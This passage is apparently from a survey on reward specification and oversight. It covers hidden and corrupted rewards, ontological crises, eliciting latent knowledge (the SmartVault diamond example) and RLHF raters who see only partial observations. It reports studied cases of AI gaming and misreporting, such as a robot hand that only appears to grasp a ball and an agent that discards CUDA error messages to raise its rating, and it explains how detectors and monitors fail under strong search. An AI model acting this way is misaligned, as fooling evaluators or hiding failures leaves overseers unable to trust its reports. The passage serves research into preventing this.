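Some goals about what happens after the agent is gone are also excluded. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by stopping bullets with its own body. Her mathematics assumes an endless series of observations, so one could model a destroyed robot as receiving a special blank observation forever. But then every future after its destruction is the same instrumental state, with one fixed reward, whether or not the person lives.

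One could instead treat the destroyed robot as a ghost that keeps seeing the world but can't affect it, though Kosoy calls this a very fragile construct. Allowing unobservable rewards for the "dead" states also solves the problem, but then the agent is no longer guaranteed to be able to learn. Kosoy is more hopeful about requiring an external advisor to approve irreversible actions, so that the robot can rely on the advisor's judgment about a world it will no longer observe. She thinks a guarantee for this version is plausible but hasn't proved one.

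### Reward that continues while the supervisor is away

The monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, is a more practical model of unseen reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

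A Mon-MDP has two linked parts, an environment and a monitor, and the agent chooses an action for each. The environment produces a reward r_E, and the monitor produces a reward r_M, which is often negative. The agent always sees r_M, but it sees either the true value of r_E or the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reading". Its objective is to maximize the discounted sum of r_E + r_M, so environment rewards count in full whether or not it sees them.

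*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a small example to show why ordinary exploration fails in this setting. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin just to its left and a large coin at the far right end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it has pushed a button that turns monitoring on. Monitoring reduces its reward by 1 per step, so the best policy is to collect the large coin with monitoring off.

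Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning that they assume anything untested is very good and lower that estimate if the reward turns out to be smaller. Suppose the small coin is worth 1 and the large one 10, but the agent initially believes that each is worth 20. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The left coin is one move away and the right coin is four.

| Plan | What the agent expects | What it would really earn |
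|---|---|---|
| Left coin, monitoring off | 20 | 1 |
| Left coin, monitoring on | 19 | 0 |
| Right coin, monitoring off | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Right coin, monitoring on | 11.1 | 3.9 |

The agent goes left with monitoring off, sees ⊥, and has no reason to revise its estimate, so it repeats this forever. It could learn whether the estimate is correct only by choosing a plan that looks worse to it.

Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploring from seeking reward. At step t, their agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often, and N is the number of times it has tried that pair. If log t / N is above a threshold, the agent goes to that state and tries that action, however bad it looks. Otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. This makes it push the button and visit both coins, and it explores less and less because log t grows slowly. They prove that the agent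 eventually learns an optimal policy if it can reach every state, can observe every environment reward somewhere, and never receives a false reading.

### Rewards that stay hidden

Often the agent can't observe some rewards anywhere. If this means that no single policy is best in all the worlds that fit the agent's observations, the Mon-MDP is called unsolvable. Kazemipour and colleagues have their agent assume the worst about such rewards. If one path leads to gold and another to a reward it can never observe, the agent takes the gold, even though the other reward might be worth more.

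Pessimism could also stop the agent from looking for rewards it could observe with some effort. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, it seeks readings it has never obtained, favouring actions it hasn't tried often enough to rule out. In the others, it pursues reward and assigns the lowest possible value to every reading it has never obtained. They prove a bound on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best pessimistic policy. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so a monitor that works 5% of the time can make learning about 20 times slower than one that always works.

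In one test, a grid held gold worth 0.1, a treasure worth 1 and a snake worth −10. Some cells also carried a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. Monitoring reduced the reward by 0.2 per step. On average over 30 runs, the new algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the hidden penalties, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 algorithm kept entering the cells with hidden penalties. Over 48 benchmark tasks, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. Giving it the workings of the 5% monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by about 30%.

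The hidden cells in this test actually had the worst possible reward, so pessimism was bound to look good. The older algorithm started with random guesses about rewards, and Kazemipour and colleagues note that it too would eventually find the best pessimistic policy if its initial guesses were low. The comparison on the grid is therefore better evidence about what to assume about hidden rewards than about how to explore.

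An agent can also guess hidden rewards from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for watering the floor. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible states, too many to list in a table, so a neural network learned to predict rewards from the rewards the robot had seen.

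In the first experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward network, it learned the task and then stopped asking. Robots using two simpler methods earned less reward. One treated missing rewards as zero and kept asking all the time, and the other discarded steps with missing rewards and asked whenever it watered a plant.

Next, Mohammedalamen and Bowling showed the robot rewards only in the left half of the room. The robot watered plants about equally well in both halves, although this task is formally unsolvable. Nothing it observed showed that watering was good on the right. It succeeded because the plants on the right looked the same as those on the left, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling had built the world so that the plants were the same.

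They then put four cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never saw. The cacti had a different code from the ordinary plants in the robot's input, but the robot watered them about as often.

As a remedy, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points and chose policies that scored well under the most pessimistic networks in random groups of ten. In this experiment the robot could see the effects of watering cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar type 4.0 times per episode on average, compared with 3.3 times for standard plants in the monitored half. The 4.0 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.0. The cautious policies watered the unfamiliar type about a fifth as often, and watered standard plants slightly more often than the ordinary robot did. However,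 leaving an unfamiliar plant dry may not be the safe choice, since a thirsty plant could die.

### When the reading itself may be false

Mon-MDPs usually assume that a reading is either true or missing. The 2017 work on corrupted reward channels by Everitt and colleagues drops this assumption. Each state s has a true reward R(s) and a corruption function C_s, and the agent sees only

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

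In an uncorrupted state, C_s leaves the number unchanged. When the house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, C_s turns every number into 1.

When any corruption is possible, the agent can't distinguish a world from its twin, where each true reward is 1 − R instead of R. Everitt and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the agent's worst-case regret. Over t steps, a policy that earns G in the first world earns t − G in the twin. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world. The highest total in the twin is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin. These sum to M − m, so at least one is (M − m) / 2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy, even the best agent has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst one. For example, if the robot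 leaves the shower to bake cakes, it can't rule out that the cake reward is the false one.

A faulty state can overstate its own reward, but feedback from outside that state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled, can contradict it. Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state gives false readings. Each pair in the table gives the reward of state 1 and then of state 2, with a question mark for no reading.

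| | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports only on itself | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state reports on both | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With self-reports, the agent can dismiss either reading by assuming that one state is faulty. When both states report (0, 1), any other answer would be right only if both states were faulty. Similarly, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

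Watching a supervisor act gives less protection, because the supervisor's actions mostly carry information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where the agent always misperceives the supervisor's action in one state. The agent concludes that the supervisor wants to be in that state, and stays there.

Where no outside feedback is available, they suggest that the agent pick at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of going to the highest. This is called quantilisation. If at most q of the |S| states are faulty, and with the right cutoff for "high", the average regret per step is at most

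1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With 0.1% of states faulty, the bound on regret is about 0.06, while agents that choose the single best-looking state can have a regret close to 1. The bound assumes that good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state. A more general version needs too much data and computation to be practical.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) later applied decoupling to deep reinforcement learning. Its agent takes one action but requests approval of another, which it samples separately. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the inflated rating usually goes to a different action, so tampering doesn't reliably raise its own rating. A comparison agent requests approval of the action it is taking, which helps show whether the separation is needed to prevent tampering or whether making the agent short-sighted is enough.

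Statisticians' methods for bad data run into a similar limit. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers rewards that are false only with probability ε, and proves a lower bound using two worlds with the same distribution of readings but different true averages. For example, with ε = 0.1, the true reward in one world could be 1 with probability 4/9 and every false reading could be 1, so the agent would see a 1 with probability 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5. In the other, the true reward could be 1 with probability 5/9 and every false reading could be 0. The agent would again see a 1 with probability 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, so more data couldn't reveal which average is right.

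An agent may not use the extra evidence properly even when it settles the question. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a record of a game with two buttons, one of which earned a point. For four rounds, a reporter gave the results accurately. After that, the buttons might have swapped, the reporter might have started reversing every result, or both, or neither. The models also saw one verified result alongside the reporter's claim for that round. Since a reporter that starts lying in this game never stops, that one comparison is enough to tell whether the reporter has started lying.

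Two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, caught lying reporters almost every time, but they also accused honest ones. When nothing had changed, Qwen called honest reporters liars 38% of the time and Llama did so 26% of the time. When the buttons had swapped, those rates rose to 58% and 48%. Under a strict reading of the rules that Nik Khah fixed in advance, only the 38% counts in full, partly because the models sometimes misread the swapped cases even with the answer printed in the prompt. Irrelevant details also affected their judgments. Qwen cleared honest reporters about 35 percentage points less often when the verified result came from the sixth round instead of the fifth, and Llama's answers depended on which letter stood for "honest". Both models are from 2024 and had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that can work through the comparison may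 do much better.

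## Specifying a goal about a real diamond in a learned model of the world

Suppose designers want an AI to keep a diamond in a vault. The AI has a camera and a world model that it learned by predicting what the camera will show. Following Hibbard, the designers could compute utility from the world model instead of the camera images, but then they would have to work out which of the model's unlabelled numbers represent the diamond.

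In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call goals about the world outside the agent's sensors "environmental goals". In their example, designers want an AI to put a sandwich in a room, and they train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The resulting data fit the goal of providing a sandwich and the goal of fooling the camera, the scale and the person equally well. Better sensors would help for a while, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that they would keep working as systems become more capable.

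### Using one real sandwich as a reference

They sketch a way to define the goal without labelling the model's variables. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the AI watches, and the designers record the state G that the world model assigns to that moment. They also need a function φ that compresses any state into a short list of numbers. The utility of a state S is then

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

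so states that resemble G score higher.

Whether this works depends on φ. Suppose the AI props up a photo of a sandwich, puts a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks the person into pressing the button. The sensors read the same as with a real sandwich, but moving the camera would expose the photo. If φ keeps whatever information helps predict later observations, it should distinguish this state from one with a real sandwich. This fails if the AI enters a delusion box that imitates a real sandwich whatever the AI does next, because no later observation would differ.

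Taylor and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the box closes, the AI could still look around and find no sandwich, so that state is far from G. If the distance is 10 and φ can move by at most 1 per step, the first state inside the box is still at least 9 away. After ten steps in the box, though, φ could reach G without breaking the limit. They present this as an idea that still needs formal work and experiments.

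### When the model changes

A goal can also lose its meaning when the AI replaces its world model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that should keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't have atoms as basic objects, the definition no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model.

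His solution is to translate each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. If φ(s | s′) is the probability that new state s′ corresponds to old state s, the new utility is

U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) · U(s)

To find φ, he also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair that best lets each model imitate the other. Starting from a new state, one should be able to translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in reverse, and translated states should predict the same observations. The maps minimise the total mismatch

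Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action x, A holds the probabilities of observations, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the observation terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices, so this version follows his description in words.)

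He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from ten runs of a simple search was:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
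| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so its old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still goes to the right end. This is an easy case because the right end has its own observation. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, and the middle cell would count as about half a success.

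De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That holds for the ends, but by his figures, the middle cell of the new corridor has only a 28% chance of coming back as itself. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. Because it compares only the structure of the models, it can't distinguish a real diamond from a fake that has exactly the same role in the agent's predictions. Kosoy's rewards defined by experiments have the same limit.

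*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) shows how badly an agent could behave if its goal isn't translated when its model of the world changes. Programmers want the agent to make diamond, so they label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the agent's model. Later the agent learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no atoms as basic objects. The tool finds no carbon, so every plan scores zero in this model. The agent may still give a probability of one in a million to worlds with indivisible carbon atoms hidden somewhere. Since all plans tie in the other worlds, it would choose its plan based only on what happens in these unlikely ones.

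A person would say that "carbon" meant a nucleus with six protons all along. The ontology identification problem is to get an agent to make this connection itself. Soares suggests that the agent could take the things the programmers labelled and look for them again in each new model. He thinks this requires researchers to understand models with several levels of description, because people rarely think about diamonds, or anything else, atom by atom.

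### Values about things that may not exist

De Blanc and Soares start with a goal written in terms of a known model, whereas most people's goals refer to the models in their own heads. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth treats a person as an ideal expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends on the variables in that person's model of the world. Most of these variables are latent, which means the person infers them rather than observing them. For example, people want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy, even if they will never meet them or find out whether they are happy.

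The pointers problem is to say what the variables in a person's model of the world correspond to, either in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means. Some variables may correspond to nothing. A person might value the happiness of ghosts, but an AI that wants to help can't make ghosts happy if there are none. The concept of a tree is more promising. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one gives information about the rest, so even an alien with a very different model would find the concept useful.

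An AI that adopted the person's model of the world could define the person's values but might predict badly. The AI's own model might predict well, but it might have no variable that matches what the person cares about. Wentworth describes an AI that tries to avoid this problem by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. People give low ranks to worlds where they see mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

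Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could foresee the effects. Watching people's behaviour also gives incomplete evidence, because they act on their beliefs about the latent variables rather than on the true values. Their choices also reveal little about how much they care about things they can't affect.

### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, frame the problem as one about training. Their example is the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with many devices for stopping thieves. A learned predictor forecasts the camera video that each sequence of actions would produce, people rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video would be rated highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper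 with the camera while the video still looks fine.

The predictor presumably has to represent the tampering internally to forecast that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

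Training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For instance, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the translator can check the positions inside the vault for a diamond. But training could also produce a human simulator, which infers what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted video.

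| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes | None |

Both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss, and the data can't determine which one training will find. If the labellers include the perfect fake and mark it "yes", the direct translator makes one error and the human simulator makes none, so careless labels favour the wrong reporter.

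Christiano and colleagues test possible fixes by looking for any plausible case in which they fail. One fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

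The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels whenever the predictor detects the trick. But unlike the direct translator, it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

Another fix is to penalise reporters for the computation they use. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator might only need to look it up, whereas the human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning for every question. However, a very large predictor could spread the answer over a huge number of variables. For example, if translation takes ten billion steps and imitating a person takes one billion, the penalty selects the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the others they consider. A training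 set with hard enough reasoning problems might make imitation require more computation than translation, but they leave open whether anyone can build one.

In these arguments, one plausible counterexample is enough for a method to count as failed, so they don't show that the method would usually fail. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then held a contest for proposals, evaluated 30 of them and awarded $70,000 to eight people. Even a direct translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* (2022) argues that with some reasonable predictor designs, the translator would answer "yes" wherever the diamond really was, even though the plan contained all the information needed to locate it.

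### Finding truth among other features

Most experiments on recovering such knowledge use language models, because researchers can compare a model's internal activity with answers they already know. In one widely used method, from 2022, they make two versions of a question about a claim, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No", and record the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each version. Without using labels for the correct answers, they then look for a direction in these numbers along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores, since a claim and its denial can't both be true.

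But many other features would also pass this test. If a prompt mentions that a character agrees with a claim, "the character agrees" flips between the two versions just as truth does. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues examined this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), using a range of methods, some without labels and others trained on labels for an easier task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one wrong. In each pair, they added a distracting feature, such as a character's agreement, extra punctuation or a different tense, to one solution chosen at random.

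The methods did worse when the distraction was prominent enough. In another test, on politicians' statements, most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. No method did reliably well on any of the study's three challenges, which were prominent distractions, training sets with few or no examples of one answer (such as 99% harmless computer commands), and questions with no definite answer. Combining several predictors, or combining labels for easy tasks with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly.

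Canavan and colleagues also had to decide which end of each direction found without labels meant "true". They chose the end that scored better, which requires knowing the right answers. Nobody could do this when people can't tell whether the diamond is in the vault, so a reporter might be consistent but get everything backwards.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a related failure of a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. The researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun, but asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance at picking the poems they preferred. It could hardly have guessed an arbitrary preference, but the test shows that a goal needs some link to the concepts the model already uses.

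Searching for knowledge is easier when researchers know what they are looking for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fit a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. In the most effective techniques for discovering the secret, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without any need to look inside the network. It is unclear how well this would work on knowledge that a model never learned to put into words.

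*MechELK* (2026) does look inside the network. It splits the network's activity into many features and finds the ones that seem to carry an answer. It then intervenes on the network to check that these features aren't just correlated with the answer, and uses them to bring the answer out without retraining. *MechELK* reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's ordinary answer was wrong or evasive. This is strong evidence that outputs can leave out information the network contains. But an owner relying on such a method for the vault would also need to recognise the remaining fifth or so of cases, where it didn't find that knowledge.

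### Describing a judge who can't be fooled

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to use imperfect evaluators instead of finding better ones. They label each training example with a description of its evaluator. When they use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator and hope the model has learned how answers change with the evaluator's quality. For the vault, this would mean asking the human simulator to simulate someone who can't be deceived.

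In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, correcting the mistake earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt included its value. In testing, the prompt described an evaluator with s = 0.

| Training | Agrees with wrong answers | Accuracy |
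|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The runs behind the averages varied. Six of the nine runs with correct descriptions learned to respond strongly to them, but the other three kept agreeing with users as the original model had. The test was also easier than the vault problem because its training included evaluators who rewarded the truth. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user already earned more than agreeing, whereas people who label videos of the vault can't reward a reporter for noticing a perfect fake.

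The other experiment comes closer to this, because none of its evaluators was sound. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, then asked it for unbiased writing. With correct descriptions of the viewpoints, 64.8% of the outputs were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions recovered slightly less than half of the loss. The grader was another language model, closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as an indication of the effect's direction.

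### What a world model leaves out

A predictor like the SmartVault's is closer to a robot's world model than to a chatbot, and such a model may lack the information that the goal depends on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) considers a cooking robot that should avoid overheating food but learned its model from ordinary colour images, which may not show heat. The paper proposes using other kinds of sensor data during training, so that the model at least represents uncertainty about what it can't observe.

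*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tests how training affects what a model contains. The researchers built a simulated world with hidden physical properties that change from one episode to the next. They trained models that differed in one respect at a time, such as which sensors they received, which they had to predict, and how far ahead they had to predict. Then they checked whether they could recover each property from the model's internal state with a linear formula, and whether the model's forecasts depended on that property.

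The choice of what to predict affected which properties the formula could read. This suggests training the vault's predictor to forecast the pedestal's weight as well as the video, even if the final system has no scale. However, the two checks can give different results, because a formula may read a property that doesn't affect the forecasts, or miss one that does. In the first case, designers who attached a goal to the number the formula reads could be rewarding something that has no effect on the model's predictions.

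The forecast may also be wrong, and then even a perfect translator passes on the error. A bad forecast still looks plausible, so the error ordinarily goes unnoticed until the forecast can be compared with what happens. *MEND* (2026) looks for such errors in world models that predict in their own internal encoding. At best, given one faulty forecast and one sound one, its detector would rate the faulty one as more suspicious 80% of the time. That would be useful for deciding when to call a guard, but it is far from a reliable statement about the diamond.

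### Good concepts under a strong search

The hopeful view is that learned models contain human concepts anyway, because these concepts help with prediction. A commenter on Turner's *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* cites a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a text-predicting network that tracked whether the text was positive or negative. The commenter thinks refining such concepts and finding them again in more advanced models are neglected but not hopeless problems. The experiments with language models support at least the claim that learned models often contain useful concepts.

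Another participant doubts that this would be enough to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. The worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises it. A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, says that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If asked to make screwdrivers cheaply, it might make extremely tiny ones, because no example ruled them out. A concept narrow enough to exclude every odd case might also exclude all new screwdrivers.

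A strong search can find mistakes in a diamond detector that testing misses. Suppose the detector wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. Designers who try it on 1,000 random plans have a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. A planner that compares a million plans will find about 100 that the detector wrongly approves, and if faking a diamond is easier than guarding one, the plan with the highest score may well be one of these.

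The optimistic participant accepts this danger but compares it to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier label a dog as a cat. Researchers have had some success in training classifiers to resist these. The participant recalls that changing a picture until one such classifier labeled it a dog also made it look like a dog to people. A diamond-maker with a similarly robust concept of diamond might produce real diamonds, though perhaps only in the traditional shape. Taylor and colleagues are less encouraged, because networks trained on many adversarial examples are still vulnerable to others.

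This makes a detector safer to use as an alarm than as a goal. If the planner chooses its plan without using the detector, its choice doesn't favor plans that the detector misjudges. But the owner will want another plan whenever the alarm sounds, and if the system keeps searching until a plan passes, it is again selecting plans by whether they pass the detector.

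## Human judges who see only part of what the system did

A planner could satisfy the vault's diamond detector without protecting the diamond, and a simulated robot fooled human judges in a similar way. The robot was meant to grasp a ball, and it learned from people who compared short videos of its attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how it placed its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. They could do this because someone noticed the trick and knew what information the video lacked.

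### Fitting a reward function to comparisons

The robot's training method was an early form of RLHF, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up to video games and simulated robots. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of a predicted reward r̂.
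2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network adjusts r̂ to fit all the comparisons so far.

To connect rewards with choices, the method assumes that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂))

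where each sum adds up the predicted rewards over one clip. A clip that scores 1 more than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 more should win 95% of the time. Training changes r̂ to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10% of answers are random, since people sometimes slip even when the difference is obvious.

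Learning from human comparisons takes little human effort. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the backflip it produced was less elegant.

This method's predicted reward depends on observations and actions, so it can have the same blind spots as a reward based on camera pictures. The robot hand shows that mistaken labels are a separate problem. If people label a near miss as a grasp, the function that best fits their labels will reward near misses, even if it receives the full state as input.

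### What the training maximises

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically, with an agent that sees the full state and a human rater who doesn't. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and a hand in front of the ball looks to the rater exactly like a grasp.

1. The robot goes through a sequence of states s, which has a true return G(s), the sum of its rewards.
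2. The rater sees only the observations o = O(s), in this case the video.
3. The rater forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened. On seeing an apparent grasp, say, the rater thinks it is real with probability 0.9.
4. The rater values the video at its expected return under this belief, Σ_s B(s | o) G(s), which is 0.9.
5. The rater compares two videos by these expected returns, and chooses the better one more reliably when the difference is larger.

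Standard RLHF ignores the third step and treats the choices as comparisons of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns, up to a constant, the function

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

G_obs(s) is how good the sequence s looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues write J(π) for the average of G under a policy π and J_obs(π) for the average of G_obs. Training favours policies with the highest J_obs. If an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly fails, its J_obs is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Holding the hand in front of the ball has a J_obs of 0.9, although its J is 0.

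The learned reward is like the human simulator in the vault example because it tracks what a person would believe. The agent doesn't need to know there is a rater, unlike the language models that reason about their graders. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward function.

The gap between J and J_obs would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy the robot was following and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater would know that this robot never grasps the ball, whatever the video looks like. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

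### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater overestimates a sequence when G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Let E⁺(π) be the average overestimate under a policy, counting zero when there is none, and let E⁻(π) be the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues use these to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has both a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and it makes the rater overestimate more.
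- *Overjustification* means that the policy has both a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It corrects the rater's underestimates, but at the expense of what the rater actually wants.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how much work they did, the advisor is better informed but the time is wasted.

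Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If a policy π_obs is optimal under J_obs but not under J, and a policy π* is optimal under J but not under J_obs, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The theorem follows from the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy. The policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem therefore classifies the failures but can't be used to predict how often they happen.

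### An installation log with a missing error

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with a software agent that installs graphics drivers and can then install a package called CUDA. It can run the CUDA installation command normally or add a suffix that discards error messages. The rater sees only the log.

Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and a working copy of CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the rater believes there is a one-half chance that the agent hid a failure and a one-half chance that it stopped after installing the drivers.

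A visible failure gives a total of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure gives 1 − 6 = −5, but the rater values it at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, so hiding the error improves the rating.

| After installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

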